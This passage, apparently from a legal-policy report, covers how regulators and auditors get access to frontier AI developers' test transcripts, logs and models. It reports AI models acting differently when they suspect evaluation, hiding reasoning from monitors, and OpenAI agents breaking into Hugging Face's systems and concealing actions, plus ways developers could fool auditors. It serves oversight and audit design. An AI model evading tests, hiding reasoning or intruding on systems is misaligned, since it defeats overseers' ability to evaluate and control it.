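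In their main example, a publisher sues a developer whose model has reproduced its articles. The developer says the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language. The baseline is permission to query the relevant models and see how many articles they reproduce. A request to search the training data might also pass, because the data are so vast that searching them reveals little about the developer's business. A request for the whole dataset or the model's weights would probably fail.

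If the request passes, the developer can still propose an alternative, such as a review by a neutral expert or a search run by the developer itself. The judge should accept the alternative only if it lets the requester prove the same thing and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. The judge has already counted the risk of a leak, so confidentiality is not a separate ground for refusal.

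The weakest part of the test is its definition of benefit as the cost of reproducing a record. A frontier model's weights would be very expensive to reproduce, so the test would assign them a large benefit even in a dispute about how many times the developer ran an evaluation. The benefit of a run log could not be calculated, because an outsider could not recreate the log at any cost. Cen and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can know in advance how much a record will help to prove a claim. They expect the search for alternatives to correct any overestimate, but the developer must then find an alternative to a request that should have failed earlier.

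### Adapting the test for a regulator

A regulator checking compliance may not have a cause of action, since it may not be accusing anyone. The test can still work if the baseline becomes the minimum access needed to check compliance with a stated legal duty. Cen and colleagues do not propose this adaptation. The regulator has to name the duty, because otherwise it could set the baseline as broadly as it liked.

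The adaptation also needs to redefine benefit and risk. Benefit should mean how much the records would improve the check, which avoids the problem with the price of weights. Risk should include harm to the public as well as to the developer, because the original definition covers only the developer's risk and would miss most of the harm from a leaked transcript with instructions for making a pathogen.

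### Why a ratio can mislead

The ratio can reject a request that would do much more good than the baseline:

| | Benefit | Risk | Benefit / risk | Benefit − risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Full request | 40 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| What the full request adds | 30 | 8 | 3.75 | 22 |

The full request fails because its ratio of benefit to risk is 4 and the baseline's is 5, even though its net benefit is 30 and the baseline's is only 8. A request that includes the baseline records passes only if the additional records offer at least as much benefit per unit of risk as the baseline records do. They usually won't, because the first few records tend to answer the most questions, so the test would confine many requesters to the baseline.

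The problem gets worse when the baseline is very safe. If the baseline's risk were 0.1 instead of 2, its ratio would be 100, and the full request could pass only if its risk were 0.4 or less. A developer whose basic records were harmless to disclose could more easily withhold everything else.

A requester can also exploit the ratio by bundling records. Suppose a run log has a benefit of 30 and a risk of 0.5, while a checkpoint has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 5. Access to the checkpoint would do more harm than good. But the two together have a ratio of about 6.2, so a request for both would pass.

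A marginal comparison avoids these problems. The decision-maker considers each group of records separately and grants access if the added benefit exceeds the added risk. Cen and colleagues come close to this in their second example, about a rejected job applicant, where they weigh the "added evidentiary value" of a broader request against its added cost or risk. Their formula, however, compares the totals.

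The ratio has the advantage of needing no common unit for benefit and risk. A judge only has to estimate, for example, that the full request is four times as useful as the baseline and five times as risky. To subtract risk from benefit, the judge would have to decide how much evidence is worth a given chance of a leak, which nobody can reliably measure.

But the judge doesn't need an exact exchange rate between risk and benefit. In the example, the baseline is worth producing if one unit of risk matters less than 5 units of benefit, and the additional records are worth producing if it matters less than 3.75. Someone who would grant the baseline but refuse the rest must believe the rate is between 3.75 and 5. The judge can fairly ask a developer who takes this position to explain why the rate falls in such a narrow range.

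The scores are guesses, and writing them down can make a ruling look more precise than it is. They are most useful for showing which assumption the ruling depends on. If reasonable estimates could support either ruling, the party with the burden of persuasion loses.

### A dispute over test transcripts

Suppose the developer that published a score of 20% on a biological-weapons test has signed the EU's code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most capable models, signatories report all evaluation results relevant to a model's systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The developer reported the 20% score and attached five transcripts.

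The AI Office has since obtained an index showing nine runs, including the one that scored 41%. The model attempted each of the test's 200 tasks once in eight of the runs and ten times in the 41% run, producing 3,600 transcripts in total. The AI Office asks for all of them. The developer replies that the five transcripts it sent are enough, that others contain dangerous instructions and trade secrets, and that producing them would be expensive. In this example, a neutral official rules on the dispute using the adapted test with a marginal comparison.

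The AI Office has to go first, by naming a duty and explaining how the transcripts bear on it. It loses if it says only that it is assessing compliance with the AI Act. Here it cites the duty to evaluate the model properly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the code spells out this duty by requiring state-of-the-art methods that minimise "under-elicitation", or failure to draw out what a model can do.

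The AI Office must also show that five transcripts are too few, or the request fails as unnecessary. It can do this by calculating the chance that five would miss a serious error. If a broken tool spoiled 20 tasks that the model would otherwise have solved, the published score should have been 30%, the level at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Five random transcripts from that run would have only about a 40% chance of including a spoiled task, while fifty would almost certainly include at least one.

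The developer answers that even the full set of transcripts would not show what the model could have done with better prompts. This is true, and the AI Office would need to test the model to find out. But the transcripts would help show why the model failed a task, so they are relevant. The official sets the baseline at 50 random transcripts from the published run, plus the test settings.

From this point the developer has to prove the harm it claims, and it loses if it offers nothing more. Its head of biosecurity identifies 60 transcripts with working laboratory steps, mostly from the 41% run, and shows how some of the prompts would help a competitor. The developer gives no estimate of the cost, so the official ignores that objection. The official then scores the transcripts in three groups:

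| Transcripts | Added benefit | Added risk | Benefit / risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random from the published run | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| All 2,000 from the 41% run | 22 | 5 | 4.4 |
| The other 1,550 | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |

The totals are 40 and 10, as in the earlier example. Under the original ratio test, the official would reject both larger groups, and the AI Office would never see the transcripts of the run that crossed the danger threshold. Under a marginal comparison, those transcripts are worth producing unless a unit of risk matters more than 4.4 units of benefit. The last group is harder to decide. If the official can't tell whether its risk outweighs its benefit, the developer loses because it had to prove the harm.

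The developer can still offer substitute access, and must show that it would answer the same question. It first offers its graders' written summary of each run. The official rejects this because the AI Office wants to check the graders' work. The developer then offers 50 random transcripts from each of the seven other unpublished runs, with the rest to follow if those reveal a problem. This looks adequate, so the AI Office now has to identify something the sample would miss. It can't, and it loses on this point. The official orders:

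> 1. Within five working days, the developer will produce 50 transcripts from the published run and 50 from each of the seven other runs that made one attempt per task. The AI Office will choose them at random.
> 2. Within ten working days, the developer will produce all transcripts of the 41% run. It may mask working laboratory steps if it marks each masked passage. Two AI Office staff with suitable clearance may compare the masked lines with the originals at the developer's offices.
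> 3. If the sample from any run contains an unreported tool fault or grading mistake that changed a result, the developer will produce the rest of that run within five working days.
> 4. The developer will pay for the export, and the AI Office will pay its own reviewers.
> 5. The developer may not argue that evidence is lacking if the evidence could be in transcripts it has not yet produced.

The AI Office gets 2,400 of the 3,600 transcripts immediately. The fifth item is there because a company can exploit a staged release of records. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit over alleged racial bias in handling insurance claims, the court limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the company's software tools. Cen and colleagues report that State Farm then tried to use that limited record to show that the case could not proceed as a class action. The court rejected that attempt in June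 2025 and ordered the next phase.

### Who should decide

The AI Act has no such neutral official. The Commission decides what to demand, and a court becomes involved only if the developer sues. An agency can rule quickly and may have technical staff, but it is judging its own request.

In the Meta competition case, the company bore the burden of proof. The Commission demanded three managers' documents that matched search terms as common as "for free". The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request to hand over documents* (2023) reports that the Commission threatened a fine of up to €8 million a day. The General Court dismissed Meta's challenge because the company had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023). If neither side had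 shown anything more, Meta would have lost before both the Commission and the court.

A court is more independent than an agency and can punish a party that disobeys it. But few judges can tell a broken test from a weak model, so they often rely on one side's description of its own technology. Cen and colleagues point out that when the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* excluded the raw dataset because of its size, it relied on a technical paper in which Meta explained why it had trained on fewer, better examples. Meta did not write that passage to estimate what producing the data would cost.

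The same thing happened in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), which concerned software that immigration officers used to process visa applications. The government said the software only displayed information and made no decisions. The court accepted this without seeing the software, and so ruled that most of the records the applicants requested were irrelevant.

A neutral expert could have examined these descriptions. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, US federal courts can appoint one, called a special master, for pretrial matters that a judge can't handle effectively and in time. The parties usually share the cost, which may be hard on an individual plaintiff. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the judge must reconsider any finding of fact to which one of them objects, so a developer could argue every factual dispute twice. It may also be hard to find someone who understands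 frontier evaluations and has not worked for a developer.

The best way to handle disputes between a regulator and a developer is probably to divide the work. The agency would state its purpose and make the request. A neutral technical expert, from a list both sides had approved in advance, would settle practical questions such as how long an export takes and whether the developer has masked too much. A court would decide what the law allows and hear appeals. This would keep the agency from judging its own request and the judge from having to evaluate a test log. However, adding a third decision-maker gives the developer another opportunity for delay.

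### Reading the records in private

A judge who doubts an objection can read the disputed records privately, which US lawyers call *in camera* review. This lets the judge check a claim of secrecy without showing the records to the requester. It suits a short document, such as a release memo that the developer says is privileged.

The requester may have to justify even this limited step. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the tax authority wanted a judge to listen to recordings that the Church of Scientology said were privileged. The Supreme Court held that before a judge privately reviews such material, the party alleging that it furthered a crime or fraud must give a factual basis for a reasonable, good-faith belief that the review may reveal evidence of the crime or fraud. The party does not have to prove the crime or fraud first, so the rule mostly avoids demanding evidence that the party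 could get only from the disputed material.

Private review works less well for test transcripts. Reading the 3,600 transcripts at two hours each would take one person more than three years. A judge could read a sample but might not notice that a tool had failed, and the AI Office's engineers would not be present to point it out. Private review is therefore better for deciding whether a passage is dangerous or secret than for deciding whether it matters. A judge who needs to know whether a passage matters should ask a technical neutral to read the sample too.

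The EU court's president found another solution in the Meta case. While the lawsuit continued, the Commission had to screen the sensitive documents in a virtual data room and add only the relevant ones to its file. *Virtual data room settles dispute over access to Facebook employees' sensitive personal data*, a law firm's blog post, compares this to an on-site inspection, where officials search digital files with the company's representatives present. The requester reads the documents itself and can judge which are relevant, but it can't keep private material that turns out to be irrelevant. The same method would suit transcripts that mix test results with users' conversations.

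### Deadlines for models that change quickly

A slow ruling can make a request pointless. The code of practice generally requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which suggests how quickly the facts change. Zubulake waited more than a year from her first request for documents to the ruling on who would pay for the tapes. The EU General Court decided *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023) about three years after the Commission's order, and in that time a frontier developer would probably have replaced the disputed model several times.

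Records of an old model can still be useful, because the developer may test its successor the same way. But the regulator can no longer influence the original release, and the developer may have shut down the systems needed to repeat the test. An order should therefore require the developer to preserve the relevant checkpoints and test software as soon as the dispute begins.

Each deadline also needs a default, so that neither side gains by waiting. A dispute like the one over the transcripts could follow this timetable:

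| Working day | What is due | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The request, which also requires the developer to preserve the records | The timetable does not start |
| 5 | The developer's objections, with evidence | The request stands as written |
| 8 | The AI Office's reply | The official relies on the developer's evidence |
| 15 | The ruling | The developer must produce the 50 baseline transcripts anyway |
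| 20 | The random samples | The AI Office can seek penalties |

Some requests take longer to answer, but the developer should have to show why. Under the implementing regulation for the AI Act, the European Commission may extend a deadline if the developer asks before it expires and gives reasons. The Commission must consider whether the reasons are well supported and whether the delay would harm its investigation. The regulation also treats unusable files as not received, although the developer gets a chance to fix them. This rule seems aimed at corrupt files, but a drafter could extend it to files too heavily redacted to read, like the first set of chat logs OpenAI delivered to the newspapers.

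Appeals could still delay production of the records by months, and they should do so only when a mistaken disclosure couldn't be undone. If the developer wins its appeal over the 50 baseline transcripts, the AI Office can return them and agree not to use them, with little lasting harm. A checkpoint can't be recalled once it leaks, so it should stay where it is until the appeal is over.

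## Choosing the form of access

Even after a requester wins a dispute over access, what they see depends on the form of access. A regulator might receive the same test transcripts as a two-page summary, a redacted file or a complete copy, or have to read them in a reading room. Developers usually prefer the forms that reveal least, and often propose substitute access, meaning a different record or form of access that should answer the same question.

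Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the requester needs to find out. In the dispute over the biological-weapons transcripts, the AI Office wanted to check the graders' work, so the graders' own summaries were no use to it. The summaries would have been enough if it had only wanted to know which tasks the model attempted.

### When a substitute answers the question

Access to a model doesn't show how often its developer tested it, so a developer that offers generous model access instead of a run log usually isn't providing the information requested.

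A substitute can also be relevant to the question but too weak to answer it. The requester should ask how likely the substitute would be to reveal a problem if there were one. Suppose the AI Office thinks there is a 20% chance that a broken tool spoiled 20 of the 200 tasks in the published run, and that graders would have noticed and mentioned such a fault only 30% of the time. If the graders mention no fault in their summary, the chance falls only to about 15%. If the AI Office instead reads 50 random transcripts and finds no fault, the chance falls below 0.1%, assuming its reviewers would recognise a fault. But if the testing software flags every tool failure automatically, a list of those flags might be as good as the transcripts and much safer to share.

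The developer should have to prove that its substitute is equivalent to the original, because it chose the substitute and can compare the two. The requester could not show what the substitute left out without seeing the original. In return, the requester should state its question at the start and keep to it. Otherwise, it could reject every offer by changing the question.

A trial can supply the proof. Suppose the developer offers to have an AI model screen all the transcripts for tool faults and report what it finds. A neutral expert could add 30 transcripts with realistic faults to the batch without telling the developer which ones. If the screening catches all 30, the requester can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 10% of such faults. The expert has to choose the faults because the developer could choose ones its software finds easily.

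After a successful trial, a requester that still wants the originals should have to name something the screening would miss. A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by publishing a list of substitutes it accepts for common questions. The list would create a presumption that these substitutes are adequate, so a requester that rejected one would have to explain why.

Researchers differ on how often one kind of access can replace another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that access to the model, information about it and time to test it are generally not interchangeable. For example, even with the full training data, an evaluator who can only query the model will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves).

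But the same paper describes ways that one kind of access could partly make up for a lack of another. A company that can't spare weeks for an evaluation could save evaluators time by giving them more background information. It could also show them the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so that they need fewer queries to reach a precise result. These suggestions come from earlier research and discussions with experts, so they don't show how much of one kind of access would replace another.

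### Experiments on access, data and computing power

Much of the current debate goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can query a model and read its answers but can't look inside it.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what deeper access adds and whether more data or computing power can replace it. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the audited model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, then the model's internal layers, one at a time from the output back towards the input. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the auditor's computing power, represented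 by the probe's size, and ran every combination 64 times.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average | Spot answers that the model really gave to some other input | Tell lies from honest replies |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
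| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as software does when it accepts or rejects job applicants. The probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap by comparing its average predictions for two groups. On a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, more queries reduced the error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. A developer that refused to open up such a model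 but allowed plenty of queries would offer a good substitute.

Detecting manipulated answers depended on access. In this task, a dishonest developer receives a query but returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar input that gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored each probe on how often it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

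Probes given only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of data or computing power. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains brought the average to only about 0.7, so even full access did not make detection reliable. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

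An auditor who tests a model through a developer-controlled interface therefore has little protection against a swap if the interface returns only final answers. The auditor's task in the experiment was also easier because the developer swapped the input but did not forge the model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues expect that catching a forgery would take a more sophisticated probe and many more samples.

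The lie-detection task used replies from four language models. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Probes given only the text scored from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, on the same metric as before. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added at most 0.01.

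The trade-off between access and data is clearest in this task. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral was an exception, since deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for having no internal access. A rule that set the right level of access for Llama could therefore be wrong for Mistral.

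The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie but only 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 on it, no better than guessing. Extra data and deeper access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes learned details peculiar to the lies in their training data. An auditor who asked for internal access to detect lies would therefore have to show that the detector works on the kind of lie at issue.

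These results support matching the form of access to the question, but a regulator shouldn't copy the numbers into a rule. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five input features each, and the lies came from a benchmark rather than ordinary use. The charts also show the best of the 64 runs, which overstates how well an auditor would typically do. But a better audit method might achieve more with the same access.

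Goyal and colleagues did not test documents or logs, though they name both as possible extensions, so their experiments can't show how much testing would make up for a missing record.

### When a model suspects a test

Outside testing is also a poor substitute for records if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases.

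A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion, and Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring whether models act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

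Running more tests does not solve this problem. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of tasks when it believes they are real, but in only 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, an auditor will see harm in about 0.18% of test tasks, less than a tenth of the real rate. Running ten thousand tests would only make the estimate of that 0.18% more precise. Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates models, warns that a deceptive model could look harmless in evaluations and act differently after release. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they know they are being tested.

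Records of real use are less subject to this weakness. If the developer's staff use a model for ordinary work, transcripts of that work show what it did when it had less reason to suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, and that the company also relies on monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts. An outside auditor with only query access lacks this evidence, so the developer's own practice shows why query access alone is not equivalent to access to internal records.

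A requester could also ask for the developer's test results, split by whether the model showed signs of suspecting a test. If it misbehaved in 1% of runs with such signs and 5% of runs without them, the overall score is too reassuring. The comparison would be imperfect because tasks that look artificial may differ from realistic ones in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without showing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

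Transcripts can also leave out some of a model's reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's findings, describes tests in which recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

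A transcript is still good evidence of what a model did, but it is becoming weaker evidence of why. A requester investigating a model's motives may therefore need access to its internal activity as well as the transcripts. But a log of an agent's actions is usually enough to establish whether it left its test environment.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two frameworks from January 2026 give drafters a vocabulary for these choices. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors describe what an outside evaluator receives, and sort it into three access levels:

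- **AL1:** The evaluator can query the model, including earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training, and read its reasoning. The developer gives only brief assertions about its own test results.
- **AL2:** The evaluator can also train the model further on chosen data and see its word probabilities. The developer describes its test methods in detail.
- **AL3:** The evaluator can also examine and change the model's internal activity. The developer provides full internal test reports and transcripts.

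The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues link each of their access levels (AL) to one of the code's standards. They treat AL1 as the minimum, suited to small updates and low-risk models. AL2 would suit a release with a large jump in ability, and AL3 would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation results. AL1 and AL2 both allow at least 20 working days, the period the code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

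Full transcripts are available only at AL3, which also includes the most sensitive forms of access to the model. A regulator that asked for "AL3" just to see transcripts would be asking for much more than it needed, and would invite a security objection unrelated to the transcripts. The framework lets companies mix levels, so the regulator should instead ask for AL3 information with AL1 access to the model, or with no access to the model.

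The four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information and the company's written statements | Some honest mistakes, mainly about one system |
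| AAL-2 | Months | Also samples of training and test logs, computing records, governance decisions and staff interviews | More mistakes, including tests that the company did not run as described |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Also full access to the model's internals and authority to examine any concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Any significant deception |

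Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon reach AAL-2. They don't consider the two highest levels feasible yet.

In the example of the nine test runs, an AAL-1 auditor could easily miss the 41% result, because it would probably have to accept a statement that the company had reported every run. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of finding it, since it sees samples of test logs, but its sample might not include that run. Neither level is designed to catch a company that is hiding something, so a developer accused of concealment can't fairly offer an AAL-1 audit as a substitute for the run log. A law could also require developers to give every auditor the complete log, even at AAL-1, because the log is easy to export and providing it removes one of the easiest ways to mislead an audit.

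An auditor can also reach an accurate conclusion about the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness". A company may have many checkpoints, internal research models and versions for particular customers, and an auditor who finds its main product well protected may know nothing about a riskier model used only by staff. A single model can also become more dangerous if the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit. A developer that offers access to a model as a substitute should therefore have to show that the model is the one in question and has the same settings.

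### Six forms of access

Most requests for records or models end in one of six practical arrangements:

| Form | What it can prove | Leak risk | How a developer could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the developer claims happened | Very low | Omit bad results or describe them vaguely |
| Redacted copy | What the visible parts of the record contain | Low to moderate, depending on the masking | Mask embarrassing lines as dangerous or secret |
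| On-premises reading | What the originals contain | Low, though readers remember what they see | Supply an incomplete set, too little time or poor software |
| Supervised queries | How a model behaves, or what a database contains on the points checked | Low to moderate, rising with the number and detail of answers | Connect the requester to a different model or database |
| Code run by the developer | Totals and patterns in data that the requester never sees | Low if the output contains only totals | Run the code on altered data, or change the output |
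| Full copy | What the originals contain, with time to analyse them again | High | Leave out or alter records before copying them |

A summary can be as short as a yes-or-no attestation. Charnock and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement proves little about the results, but it may expose the company to a penalty if it is false. Summaries are more useful when the requester can compare a random selection of them with the originals. Suppose a developer has written misleading summaries of 20 of 2,000 transcripts. Checking 100 at random gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 gives about 96%.

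Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This prevents a manager from softening the summary line by line, but whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions can still influence the result. The requester should write the instructions, and both sides should agree on the model.

Redacted copies work well when the reviewer's question can be answered without the sensitive material. For example, a developer can remove the prompts column from a run log, and the log will still show how many runs there were. Redaction works badly when the sensitive material is the evidence, as when a regulator wants to know whether the model's laboratory instructions were correct. In either case, someone with clearance should check a sample of the redacted copies against the originals.

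On-premises reading avoids most arguments about redaction, because the requester sees everything but takes away only notes. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, who read it at the company under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically and a record of each file opened. These precautions can't stop evaluators who work for several developers from carrying know-how from one developer to another, so restrictions on evaluators' later work may matter more than on-site security.

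A developer that controls the room also controls how quickly the requester can work, as the newspapers complained after their experts searched OpenAI's training data. An order for on-premises reading should therefore specify the software, the opening hours and how much extra time the requester gets if the system fails.

With supervised queries, the requester asks questions and the developer's system answers them. This suits model weights, which can stay on the developer's servers. But Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may still be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and the developer can limit this risk by capping the number of queries or rounding the probabilities.

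Unlike the European Commission, most requesters can't order a developer to stop logging their queries, so they may need a neutral party to hold the logs. An auditor can check that it is querying the right model by comparing statistical patterns in the model's answers with those of the released version, a method Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-2. This comparison would reveal a substituted model more readily than it would reveal a few selectively altered answers.

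The developer can run the requester's code on its own systems, so that the data stay there. The requester might write a program that counts how many of 40,000 transcripts contain a tool failure and returns only the total. The developer should be able to read the program first, because it could copy whole transcripts into its output, by mistake or by design. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI's searches for six-word sequences from the newspapers' articles follow a similar principle.

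The requester has to trust that the developer used the right data and reported the real output. The requester can test this by having a neutral expert add records with known features, as in the trial of the screening software, and check that the total changes by the expected amount. Publishing the dataset's hash in advance would also expose later changes to the data. As with the index of test runs, the requester still has to check separately that the dataset was complete when it was hashed.

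A full copy lets the requester repeat an analysis months later, use its own software and answer questions it had not thought of at the start. It is also the hardest form of access to reverse, since the developer can't verify that every copy is gone. Even a full copy doesn't prove that the record is complete, because the developer could have deleted the 41% run before copying the log.

One request can combine several of these forms. In the example of the nine runs, the AI Office could take a copy of the run log with the prompts masked, since the rest of the log would be of little use to a thief. It could receive the transcripts of the 41% run on the terms the official ordered. To repeat the test, it could query the checkpoint on the developer's servers. It should read the original release memo rather than a summary, because the managers who overruled the objections to the release would probably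 be the ones summarizing them.

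## Setting access rights for private auditors

Unless a law provides otherwise, a developer that gives an outside auditor access decides what the auditor may investigate, see and publish. OpenAI was unusually open with the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but it still set limits on all three.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On July 29, 2026, about two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and published their findings on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

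The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It was limited to June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own infrastructure after that. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 as the starting date, probably because nearly all the transcripts date from then or later. Answering all seven questions, even perfectly, would not show whether OpenAI could safely run such tests again.

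OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators checked the larger set by taking 100 random messages that agents had posted to each other and looking for the transcripts in which the agents wrote them. They concluded that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. An auditor can use this method whenever two separate records cover the same events, although in this case OpenAI supplied both.

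The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 of free credits. Some of the agents in the attack had also been running on Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a rival company's model would have sent OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An auditor could avoid both problems by running an openly available model on the developer's premises, though that model might be less capable.

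OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers learn whether the redactions matter without seeing the redacted information.

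METR says it took no payment from OpenAI, but it still had reason to be tactful. It was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it acknowledges that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its findings. A law requiring developers to admit auditors would weaken this pressure, since a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing all auditors.

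OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the investigation as a third-party assessment that informed OpenAI's own analysis. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their work was not an audit of OpenAI's account.

The voluntary arrangement also had advantages. OpenAI gave the investigators more time and data than it had first agreed to, and nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth. The work took four weeks from agreement to publication, much less time than most subpoena disputes take. METR called it an excellent precedent. But if OpenAI had refused the larger set of transcripts, the investigators could only have reported that their evidence was incomplete.

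### When an auditor reports a limit

Financial auditors also can't compel a company to produce evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor that cannot get enough evidence on an important point must qualify its opinion, or decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a public company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified its opinion for this reason, so the company has a strong incentive to produce the evidence.

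An AI auditor's statement that it could not see certain records has no such automatic consequence, so its effect depends on what readers infer from it. Suppose 10% of the records that auditors request would reveal a serious problem, and developers refuse 80% of the requests for those records but only 5% of the rest. A reported refusal then raises the chance that the records would reveal a serious problem from 10% to 64%. If developers instead refuse 40% of the rest out of routine caution, a refusal raises the chance to only 18%.

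Reports that a developer refused to give an auditor records are most useful when developers rarely refuse for innocent reasons. A legislature can make such refusals rarer by listing records that every auditor must receive, such as an index of dangerous-capability tests.

### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a pending bill, would give private auditors a legal right to a developer's records. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought it could become part of a larger package ready for a floor vote in December.

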